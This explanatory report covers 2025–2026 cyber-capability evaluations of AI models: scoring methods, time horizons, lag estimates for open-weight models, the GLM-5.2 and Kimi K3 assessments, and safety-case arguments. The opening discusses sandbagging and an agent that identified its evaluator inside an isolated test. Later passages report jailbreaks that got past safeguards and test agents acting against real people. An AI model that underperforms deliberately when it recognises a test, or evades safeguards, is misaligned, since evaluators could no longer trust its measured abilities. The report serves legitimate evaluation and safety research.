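A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A larger token budget or a better scaffold would not necessarily raise its score in that case. The model could have learned during training that showing dangerous abilities leads to restrictions, or somebody could have trained it to hide them. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have reported catching a model sandbagging in a cyber test.

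To lower its score deliberately, a model would need to recognise that it was being tested, and agents can sometimes find clues. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an AI agent running in an isolated environment on its research platform had identified the institute by name despite AISI's initial countermeasures, and had also worked out who one of its human operators was. This shows that an agent can learn who is running an isolated test, but not that any model has used such information to lower its score.

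Detecting sandbagging is difficult because a deliberate failure can look like an ordinary one. An evaluator might become suspicious if a model failed easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same kind, but models can also be uneven without sandbagging. UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set. In December 2025, it published an "auditing game" that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging. In such games, one team prepares models that may be hiding an ability and another team tries to identify them. Researchers can measure how well a method works because they know which models are hiding an ability, which they don't know when they test a new frontier model.

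The cheating results are modest evidence against widespread sandbagging, since a model that breaks the rules to get a flag is evidently trying to succeed. But this evidence covers only the runs in which models cheated, and a model could try hard on one task and hold back on another. Possible sandbagging matters most when a low score is the main reason to believe a model is safe.

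## Turning many scores into one number, a trend or a gap in months

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, and benchmarks soon become too easy for new models. Evaluators rarely run every old model on each new benchmark, so they have to combine results from different tests to follow progress over several years. CAISI places models on a common scale of ability, while AISI estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete. Both also report how many months one group of models is behind another.

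### Ability and difficulty on one scale

CAISI's scale uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. When many students answer many exam questions, the method estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is, using the same set of answers for both. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. CAISI gives this formula:

chance of success = σ(ability of the model − difficulty of the task)

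Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. CAISI chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results. More complex versions of the method give each task several numbers, but CAISI uses only difficulty because the simple version predicts results well.

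On the published scale, a model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a given task. Odds compare successes with failures, so a model that solves a task half the time has odds of 1 to 1. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1 and should solve the same task about 91% of the time. If the weaker model solves a harder task 10% of the time, its odds are 1 to 9. The stronger model's odds on that task are 10 to 9, so it should succeed about 53% of the time.

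In May 2026, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that used this scale to measure general capability. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Claude Opus 4.6 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 and GPT-5.4 mini 749. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over DeepSeek V4 Pro means its odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

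The method can also fill gaps in the data. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive challenges and used the fitted model to estimate a score of 32% for the whole set. This saves time and money, but the 32% is partly a prediction.

The formula assumes that a stronger model has a better chance on every task, which isn't always true. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but did slightly worse on CTF-Archive, so one ability value per model can't reproduce both results. The fitted abilities are a compromise that depends on which tests CAISI includes and how much each one counts.

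CAISI partly deals with this by fitting separate scales for general and cyber capability. GLM-5.2, for example, scored level with a December 2025 model on general capability but with a February 2026 model on cyber. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Cyber therefore made up only a fifth of the general score, and a model could raise that score by getting better at competition mathematics.

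### Margins of error

CAISI gives each score a 95% confidence interval. DeepSeek V4 Pro's interval runs from 772 to 828 and GPT-5.4 mini's from 703 to 795. The intervals overlap, and the 51-point difference between the two models could plausibly be due to chance. GPT-5.5's lead over both is far too large to be due to chance.

The width of an interval depends on how many tasks a model attempts and how closely their difficulty matches its ability. As a rough illustration, suppose each task is pass or fail and the model has an even chance of passing. Its score would have a margin of error of about ±106 points with 41 tasks and about ±40 with 285. If the model had a 95% chance of passing each task, evaluators would need about five times as many tasks for the same precision. Each task in a nearly saturated benchmark therefore adds little to the estimate.

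In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a cyber score for Kimi K3 with a wider interval than those of other models, because they had based it only on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. Even this wider interval allows for luck on those tasks but not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is much better or worse at hacking skills that ExploitBench doesn't test. Mythos Preview, for example, led GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but not on CTF-Archive.

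CAISI also draws a trend line through the scores of frontier models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. A frontier model here is one that scores higher than any earlier model from the same country. The shaded band around the line shows which straight lines are compatible with the data at the 95% level, assuming that progress is linear. The band describes uncertainty about the trend, so a new model can fall outside it without showing that the trend was wrong.

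Uncertainty about the trend matters a great deal when evaluators judge whether a model is unusually good. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval ran from 3 to 13 months, so the model was very probably ahead of the trend, but the size of its lead is uncertain. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

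Some earlier comparisons had found the two models about equal. Epoch AI says this was because some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview and several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated. The difference became clear on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which left the stronger model room to score higher.

### The cyber time horizon

AISI's measure is easier to picture because its unit is time. A model's cyber time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its narrow tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then used models' success rates across the tasks to estimate the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time.

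For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. This is how long the expert would take, and the model might be faster or slower. The estimate applies only to attempts limited to 2.5 million tokens on tasks like those in AISI's suite.

The horizon also depends on the success rate AISI requires. The same model would have a longer horizon at 50% than at 80%. The 50% figure may be more relevant to an attacker who can try again after a failure, and the 80% figure to one who expects a single chance. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months at both rates, so the choice of rate may have little effect on the trend.

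By February 2026, AISI's estimate for the 80% horizon was a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The growth over a year is:

growth = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

The table applies this to a 16-minute horizon and includes the shortest and longest doubling times AISI got when it left out one model at a time.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | A 16-minute horizon after a year |
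|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 45 minutes |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 1 hour 34 minutes |
| February 2026, longest with one model left out | 5.0 months | 5.3 times | 1 hour 24 minutes |
| February 2026, shortest with one model left out | 4.1 months | 7.6 times | 2 hours 2 minutes |

Over two years, doubling every eight months multiplies the horizon by eight, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by more than 34.

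The February estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's results on software engineering, so the rapid growth is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of AISI's own tasks. But the estimate had nearly halved in three months, so adding several new models can change it much more than leaving out one old model.

The November figure was also soon out of date. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends in spring 2026, so anyone who had used that figure to plan for April would have expected much weaker models. AISI could not tell whether the results were a one-off jump or the start of faster growth. The two models also solved nearly all of its longest tasks, which makes the upper end of their estimated time horizons very uncertain. AISI warns that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

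### How far open-weight models are behind

To estimate a lag in months, evaluators test a model, find an older one that performs about as well, and count the time between their release dates. In July 2026, UK AISI used this method to compare two leading open-weight models with closed-weight ones and concluded that the open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind. The gap had been 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

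The lower figure comes from UK AISI's narrow tasks, where GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed-weight models of four months earlier. On the range called The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the attack and then stalled. UK AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. UK AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges to test on.

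Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, favours the second kind of explanation in *Import AI 465*, where he suggests that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. The results fit that idea, but two models and a few ranges are not enough to establish it.

The lag also leaves out price. UK AISI compared two pairs of models on tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. It estimated that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. These tasks were easy for both models, so the savings on harder tasks may differ.

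### Why the estimates disagree

Evaluators have arrived at very different lags for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was one of the two models in AISI's July study.

| Tests | Comparable closed-weight models | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek selected | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
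| CAISI's tests in five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

The third row doesn't fit well with AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before DeepSeek V4 Pro, and AISI did not consider it a frontier model for cyber even then. If DeepSeek's model couldn't match Sonnet 4.5 on the range, the best closed-weight models had probably reached DeepSeek's level before Sonnet 4.5 came out.

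The largest disagreement, between an estimate of two months and one of eight, comes mainly from the choice of tests. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.6 on science questions and did slightly better on mathematics. But it was 14 percentage points behind on CTF-Archive, 16 behind on PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) and 17 behind on ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning). DeepSeek's report included none of those three tests. CAISI had committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked tests because the model did badly on them.

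Two of the three tests are not fully public, so a developer would find it harder to train on them, deliberately or by accident. That can't fully explain the model's poor results, because it also did badly on CTF-Archive, which is public.

Statistical error is much too small to explain the disagreement. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is about level with GPT-5, a model released some eight months before GPT-5.5. Frontier models therefore gained nearly 60 points a month, so DeepSeek's margin of error of ±28 points corresponds to about two weeks of progress.

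CAISI's eight-month gap and AISI's five-month gap measure different things, since most of CAISI's general score has nothing to do with hacking. Matching models by eye also involves some judgement. Clark reads AISI's chart as placing DeepSeek V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make its lag on narrow cyber tasks five to eight months. If that reading is right, the two institutes' estimates are closer than they appear.

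Other estimates depend on which models and dates the researchers include. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind on general capability since January 2026, half of CAISI's figure for one model. On cyber, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, a result that Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Epoch's cyber index differs from AISI's tests, so this result doesn't show that the gap has widened since July, but it gives some reason to doubt that the gap is steadily closing.

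A lag in months can also change without any change in how the models compare. Suppose open-weight models can always handle tasks half as long as the best closed models can. If the task length those closed models can handle doubles every eight months, open-weight models are eight months behind. If progress speeds up to a doubling every four months, the lag falls to four months. AISI concluded that progress had sped up between its two estimates, so this may explain some of the narrowing it measured.

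The reverse can happen when a closed-weight developer makes a sudden advance. An open-weight model that matched the frontier of five months ago is still five months behind the day after the advance, even if the difference in ability has doubled. The lag grows only as time passes without an open-weight model catching up. This is one reason for caution about UK AISI's July result. The closed-weight models the agency matched with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and UK AISI says the result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those later jumps.

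### Why a ranking does not show danger

None of these measures identifies the level at which a model becomes dangerous. CAISI's scale cannot do so by itself because only the differences between its numbers are meaningful. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every model's ability and every task's difficulty, the predicted chances of success would not change. A government could learn something about risk from a score of 800 only if someone had first decided which tasks matter to attackers and how reliably a model must solve them.

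A time horizon has a real unit, but it still doesn't show how much a model would help attackers. A two-hour task might be one that thousands of people can do, or one that very few can. A model that can do the first kind would add little to what attackers already have, while a model that can do the second might add a great deal. AISI says its time horizons do not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold, or how well models would do against defended systems.

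A lag in months is the easiest of the three to mistake for a measure of safety, because "seven months behind" sounds reassuring. Suppose the best closed-weight models can handle two-hour tasks, their horizon doubles every 4.7 months, and open-weight models stay seven months behind. Open-weight models can therefore handle tasks of about 43 minutes. A year later, though still seven months behind, they can handle tasks of more than four hours, twice as long as the best closed-weight models could handle at the start.

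The lag is more useful to defenders as a measure of how long they have to prepare. UK AISI describes it as the time organisations with access to the best closed-weight models have to fix their systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. If the July lag still held, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, would arrive between March and June 2027. This range is a rough guide for planning, because GPT-6.2 Astra may be another jump that takes longer to match.

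A lagging model can quickly reach a level that evaluators once treated as a warning sign. No model had completed the cyber range The Last Ones before April 2026. By July, Kimi K3 had completed it in one of ten attempts, although UK AISI and CAISI rated the model significantly below the best closed-weight models.

GLM-5.3 raises the same concern about exploits. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete exploits on its own. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered this ability serious enough to restrict access to Mythos Preview. The paper's authors work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but an outside researcher has found something similar. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases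 at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. People running those releases would have been just as exposed if the best closed-weight models had been a year ahead instead of six or seven months.

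## Preliminary and full assessments of open-weight models

In July 2026, government evaluators published two assessments of Chinese open-weight models within a week. CAISI first tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers for about three weeks and called the result a full assessment. AISI and CAISI then jointly published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, a few days before its weights were due to be released. Both assessments placed the Chinese model well behind the best American ones. The evaluators had much less evidence on Kimi K3, but they published their assessment while Moonshot could still have delayed the release.

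### CAISI's 2025 reports

CAISI had already compared Chinese and American models in September 2025, when it reported on three DeepSeek models. In December, it published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, and listed DeepSeek's results beside it. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on the two cyber benchmarks.

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
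| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI's open-weight model) | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

CAISI concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but was still behind leading American models, even older ones such as GPT-5 and Opus 4, on hacking tasks. It called the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber. That description seems fair. The two models tied on Cybench, and although Kimi K2 Thinking led by almost 14 points on CVE-Bench, CAISI's version of that benchmark has only 15 tasks, so the lead amounts to about two tasks. CAISI has also found that models sometimes passed a few of those tasks through loopholes. Readers can check CAISI's description because it named the comparison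 models and gave their scores.

Moonshot had released the weights on 6 November, 36 days before CAISI published its results, so the evaluation came too late to affect the release. CAISI also found that in the model's first month, people downloaded it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face only 10% as often as they had downloaded DeepSeek R1 in the same period. Download counts help show how many businesses might be using the model, but they are a poor measure of misuse, since an attacker needs only one copy.

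### The full assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights, and published it on 17 July. It covered the model's general abilities, hacking ability and safeguards, and tested whether an attacker could hijack the model with instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents. CAISI gave these scores, in percent, for the two main cyber benchmarks:

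| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not tested | 32 (partly estimated) |

GLM-5.2 trailed all three closed-weight models on both tests. Its 17-point gap to Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench is far too large to be due to chance. The nine-point gap on CTF-Archive is probably real too, but this is less certain because the scores are less precise.

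CAISI called GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" and judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also places GLM-5.2 in a similar range to Opus 4.6, but describes it as less reliable. AISI found the two models similar on its narrow tasks. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is well supported because three evaluators reached it using different tasks.

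Earlier press coverage was more alarming. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2's abilities as an agent rivalled those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at about half the cost, citing evaluations by two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep. On CAISI's version of ExploitBench, those closed-weight models scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2. Different tests could explain the disagreement, since a model may match a stronger one at some security work but fall behind at building exploits.

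#### Separate tests of safeguards

CAISI tested the closed-weight models' hacking ability with their developers' filters off, then tested their safeguards with the filters back on. This let it study the models' abilities separately from the help an ordinary user would get.

In one test of GLM-5.2's safeguards, CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around refusals). The jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed, so counting refusals alone would have missed part of their effect. CAISI also gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, with up to 300 turns for each, and it never refused to work on an exploit.

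These results suggest that GLM-5.2's safeguards respond more to an openly stated malicious purpose than to the work requested. A test with only malicious questions would have made the model look much safer than it was. CAISI treats even the combined results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because users can remove the refusal training.

#### What the full assessment left out

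CAISI's assessment did not include a cyber range, so it did not show whether GLM-5.2 could carry out a whole attack. Irregular's tests suggest that carrying out a whole attack was the model's main weakness. GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in Irregular's set of attack scenarios. It often completed the early stages but then failed to build on them. AISI's results on The Last Ones fit this pattern.

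The preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 did include that range. So although a full assessment is broader overall, it does not necessarily include every test from a preliminary one.

### The preliminary assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July, four days before that deadline. They described the work as "preliminary evaluations on a small set of public and private benchmarks". For hacking ability, they reported results from ExploitBench and The Last Ones. The more precise percentages below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

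| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws used to run the attacker's own code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average progress through the 32 steps of The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3's score of 32% on ExploitBench is equivalent to about five of the 16 flags available for each flaw. A model would get that score if it ran and triggered the flawed code every time but never gained a foothold inside the browser engine. Kimi K3's progress may have varied between flaws, but its average suggests that it was much better at reaching and triggering them than at turning them into attacks.

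Kimi K3 never managed to run the attacker's own code, which would have given full control of the target. If the 41 flaws are typical of recent flaws in this engine, the 95% upper confidence limit for the model's true success rate is about 7%.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and averaged only about 15 steps in the other nine. The evaluators noted that four publicly released closed-weight models had already completed the range, with the best two doing so in six and seven of ten attempts.

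Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, but TechInformed, a technology news outlet, explains that the later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Kimi K3 was therefore probably further behind the leading models than the step counts suggest.

#### The hosting problem

UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not explain. The weights were not yet public, so the two agencies may have had to use a copy on somebody else's servers. Evaluators could be reluctant to send private tests to a service whose operator can read them. But this concern can't fully explain the choice of tests, because the agencies ran a private range and left out CTF-Archive, which is public. Limits on speed or capacity may also have contributed.

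UK AISI and CAISI knew less about the version of Kimi K3 they tested than CAISI had known about GLM-5.2. CAISI had checked its own copy of GLM-5.2 against Z.ai's published scores, but the two evaluators reported no such check for Kimi K3. A hosting fault could have lowered Kimi K3's scores, and the weights Moonshot later released could have differed from the version they tested.

The evidence on safeguards was also more limited. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the simulated network. This shows that the model will do such work when asked, but the evaluators did not report testing it with openly malicious requests or jailbreaks.

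#### The unnamed comparison models

The evaluators compared Kimi K3 with "the most recent frontier cyber-capable models" but did not name all the models behind the averages, as Shen (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

The leading models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, while the best model in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, Mythos Preview, scored 57.2%. Unless the scoring had changed a great deal, the comparison group must have included a stronger model. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 are plausible candidates, since both could nearly complete The Last Ones by July, but the evaluators have not confirmed that either was included.

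On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 was far behind the newest models but fairly close to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which had led the public market a few months earlier. It trailed the newest models, which were unnamed, by 44 points. Based on the scores in the GLM-5.2 assessment, it trailed Opus 4.8 by about six points and GPT-5.5 by about nine. Those two gaps are approximate, because GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24.4% between the two publications, which suggests that the testing or scoring changed. If the same change added three points to Kimi K3's score, the real gaps would be about nine and 12 points.

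The leaders' average of 20 flaws could also hide a large difference between the two models, like the one between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the original ExploitBench test.

### "Significantly below" the frontier, but able to attack

The assessment begins by reporting that Kimi K3 "performs significantly below" the newest frontier models. The evaluators later say that it is "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it to and gives it network access. AISI had said almost the same of Mythos Preview in April.

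Both statements are accurate. The first compares Kimi K3 with other models, which had improved considerably since April, and the second describes what Kimi K3 can do. A company with a small, poorly defended network would have more reason to care about the second, because its exposure to Kimi K3 does not fall when another developer releases a better model.

The wording differs slightly. AISI called Mythos Preview "at least" capable of such attacks, which made clear that it might be able to do more. The sentence about Kimi K3 lacks "at least", though the phrase would have been just as appropriate after a shorter round of testing.

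The near-identical sentences also make the two models sound more alike than they were. Their results on the range don't clearly separate them. Two equally able models could easily differ as much as Mythos Preview, with three successes in ten, and Kimi K3, with one, although Mythos Preview also got further on average. But on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of this kind of ability, so the restriction is a poor precedent for how Moonshot should have treated Kimi K3.

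How often a model succeeds matters, as well as whether it can succeed at all. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker would need 22 attempts to have a 90% chance of completing the attack at least once. With a model that succeeds 70% of the time, two attempts would be enough.

### How people used the result

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, posted that the assessment showed Kimi K3 was behind America's leading models and that the United States still led in frontier AI. The results support the claim about Kimi K3, at least for hacking, but they only weakly support the claim about frontier AI in general, because the evaluators tested just cyber skills. Lutnick's post also left out the successful attack on the range.

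Most early headlines had the same emphasis. The South China Morning Post, which published Shen's article, used "well behind" and "significantly below" in versions of its headline, and The Decoder wrote of "a wide margin". TechInformed, writing after the weights came out, began with the completed attack instead. The same document supported all three outlets' choices, but someone who read only the headlines could easily have thought that the evaluators had cleared the model.

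Critics in online discussions argued that the tests had underestimated Kimi K3, because it uses many tokens and may have reached the 100-million-token limit on The Last Ones before doing as well as it could. This is plausible, given AISI's earlier findings about token limits and its light elicitation of open-weight models. But the objection applies mainly to the range. CAISI usually limits ExploitBench by the number of turns, so heavy token use would not explain why Kimi K3 failed to run its own code there.

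The Decoder suggested that the low exploit scores might support an accusation by Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, that Moonshot had trained its model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would contain few examples of such work, and a model trained on them might do well at programming but badly at exploits. The results fit this explanation, but they are very weak evidence of distillation because Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking skills.

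Some American politicians are more worried about Chinese models in general. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes the models' popularity partly to "near-frontier performance". It also warns that their behaviour and security may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. The performance claim concerns the general abilities that customers pay for, so it can be true even if the models are well behind on exploits. The warning about undetected differences is a reason to test more thoroughly, but it cannot show that a particular model is dangerous.

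### After Moonshot released the weights

Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. The release removed the most obvious obstacle to fuller testing. UK AISI had said in July that it intended to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public. That would have meant running the model on AISI's narrow tasks as well as its ranges. By 25 November, AISI had listed no such assessment among its published posts, and CAISI does not appear to have published one either.

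UK AISI and CAISI updated the preliminary assessment on 12 August without saying what changed. The main results match those that The Decoder reported in July, and the updated version still describes the weights' release as a future event. The update therefore seems to have been a correction or minor edit, not a new round of tests.

AISI has not explained why there has been no follow-up. It stopped some range tests in July after agents acted against real people and organisations, and spent the following months making its testing more secure, which may have caused delays. Kimi K3's size may also have made testing harder. TechInformed reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 2,800 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. Few attackers own equipment that could run it, though they could rent some or use a service that hosts the model.

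#### GLM-5.3

On 14 August, three weeks after the preliminary assessment, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, which overtook Kimi K3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered it so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part in the testing and that Z.ai then released the weights. The model has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, so it is much easier to run.

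Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than twice GLM-5.2's score, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). This result is not directly comparable with Kimi K3's 32.2%. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, shows that the company used Claude Code as the scaffold and combined the flags the model captured across three runs, which can raise a score considerably.

Independent testers also found a large improvement. In its own assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues report. Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled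 tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in Irregular's tests, the best result the company had recorded for an openly available model. GLM-5.2 had completed none of Irregular's scenarios a few months earlier.

The two-week delay did not produce strong safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests using simple techniques. The same techniques failed against safeguarded models from Anthropic, their employer, which has an interest in this comparison.

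### What a preliminary finding can support

When a release is only days away, a short test is most useful if it finds that a model can do something dangerous. For example, Kimi K3 completed an attack, and unless it cheated, a longer assessment could not overturn the finding that it can complete the range. UK AISI and CAISI could therefore warn organisations with weak defences before the weights came out, without first finding out whether the model's true success rate was 5% or 40%.

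The finding that Kimi K3 was behind the newest models at building browser exploits is fairly secure. Its score would have to more than double to reach the leaders' average, and a modest change in the test setup would not raise it that much. The preliminary tests provide much less evidence about other skills, such as breaking cryptography, attacking websites or evading detection, where the gap might have been smaller.

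The failures are the weakest basis for deciding whether to release a model's weights. Kimi K3 failed to run its own code by exploiting any of the 41 flaws, but the evaluators tested it for at most a week, with limited access. After the release, anyone can train it further, build a better scaffold for it and keep trying for years. To estimate what those people might achieve, evaluators would need to test a version without its refusal training and make a serious effort to improve its performance. They reported doing neither for Kimi K3, and CAISI also left the refusal training in place in its full assessment of GLM-5.2.

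A preliminary result can thus give a developer good reason to postpone a release, but a reassuring one is a much weaker reason for an irreversible release. A full assessment before release would have required Moonshot to delay longer than Z.ai did. CAISI needed 22 days with the weights of GLM-5.2 to complete its assessment, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for only 14 days.

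## How evaluators argue that a model falls below a threshold

Completing an attack in a test shows that a model is capable of it. Anyone who wants to call a model safe because it failed must justify a much wider claim, that it could not meaningfully help attackers. An inability argument sets out that reasoning so that others can check it. A 2024 template shows what the argument requires, and the published work of AISI and CAISI supplies only some of the parts.

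### The published template

An inability argument is a type of safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain first formally introduced safety cases in 1965, for its nuclear industry, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case is meant to last as long as the system does, so its owner has to revise it when circumstances change.

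*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to hacking. Four of its seven authors worked at AISI. The template uses an inability argument because it is the simplest one available to a developer. The developer claims that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards, whereas a developer who relies on safeguards concedes that it might. Inability is usually the only strong argument for an open-weight model, since users can remove the safeguards.

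The template starts with a broad claim, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides it into narrower claims until test results can support each one. It also lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. The argument works only if every step is right, so a reviewer who is 90% confident in each of four independent steps should be only about 66% confident that all four are right. If one step fails, the developer loses the reason for calling the model safe, although the model may still be harmless.

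*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument but does not claim that it would be sufficient or sound, even for near-future systems.

### Naming the ways harm could occur

The first step is to list "risk models", each combining an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In the template's main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as the power supply. Developers may start with the easiest routes to harm. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the AI model can't help with those, it is unlikely to be dangerous in other ways.

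That shortcut can fail because a model that confuses a beginner may still save an expert weeks of work on one difficult exploit. The template also counts help as uplift only when it raises an attacker to a higher tier, such as from non-expert to apprentice, so helping an expert attack fifty companies instead of five would not count. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for a framework that includes the number of attacks as well as the attackers' skill.

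No list of attacks can include ones that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on the developer to watch for new kinds of attack after release and to withdraw the model if necessary. But harm might come faster than the developer can react, and companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. This part of the argument mostly fails for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

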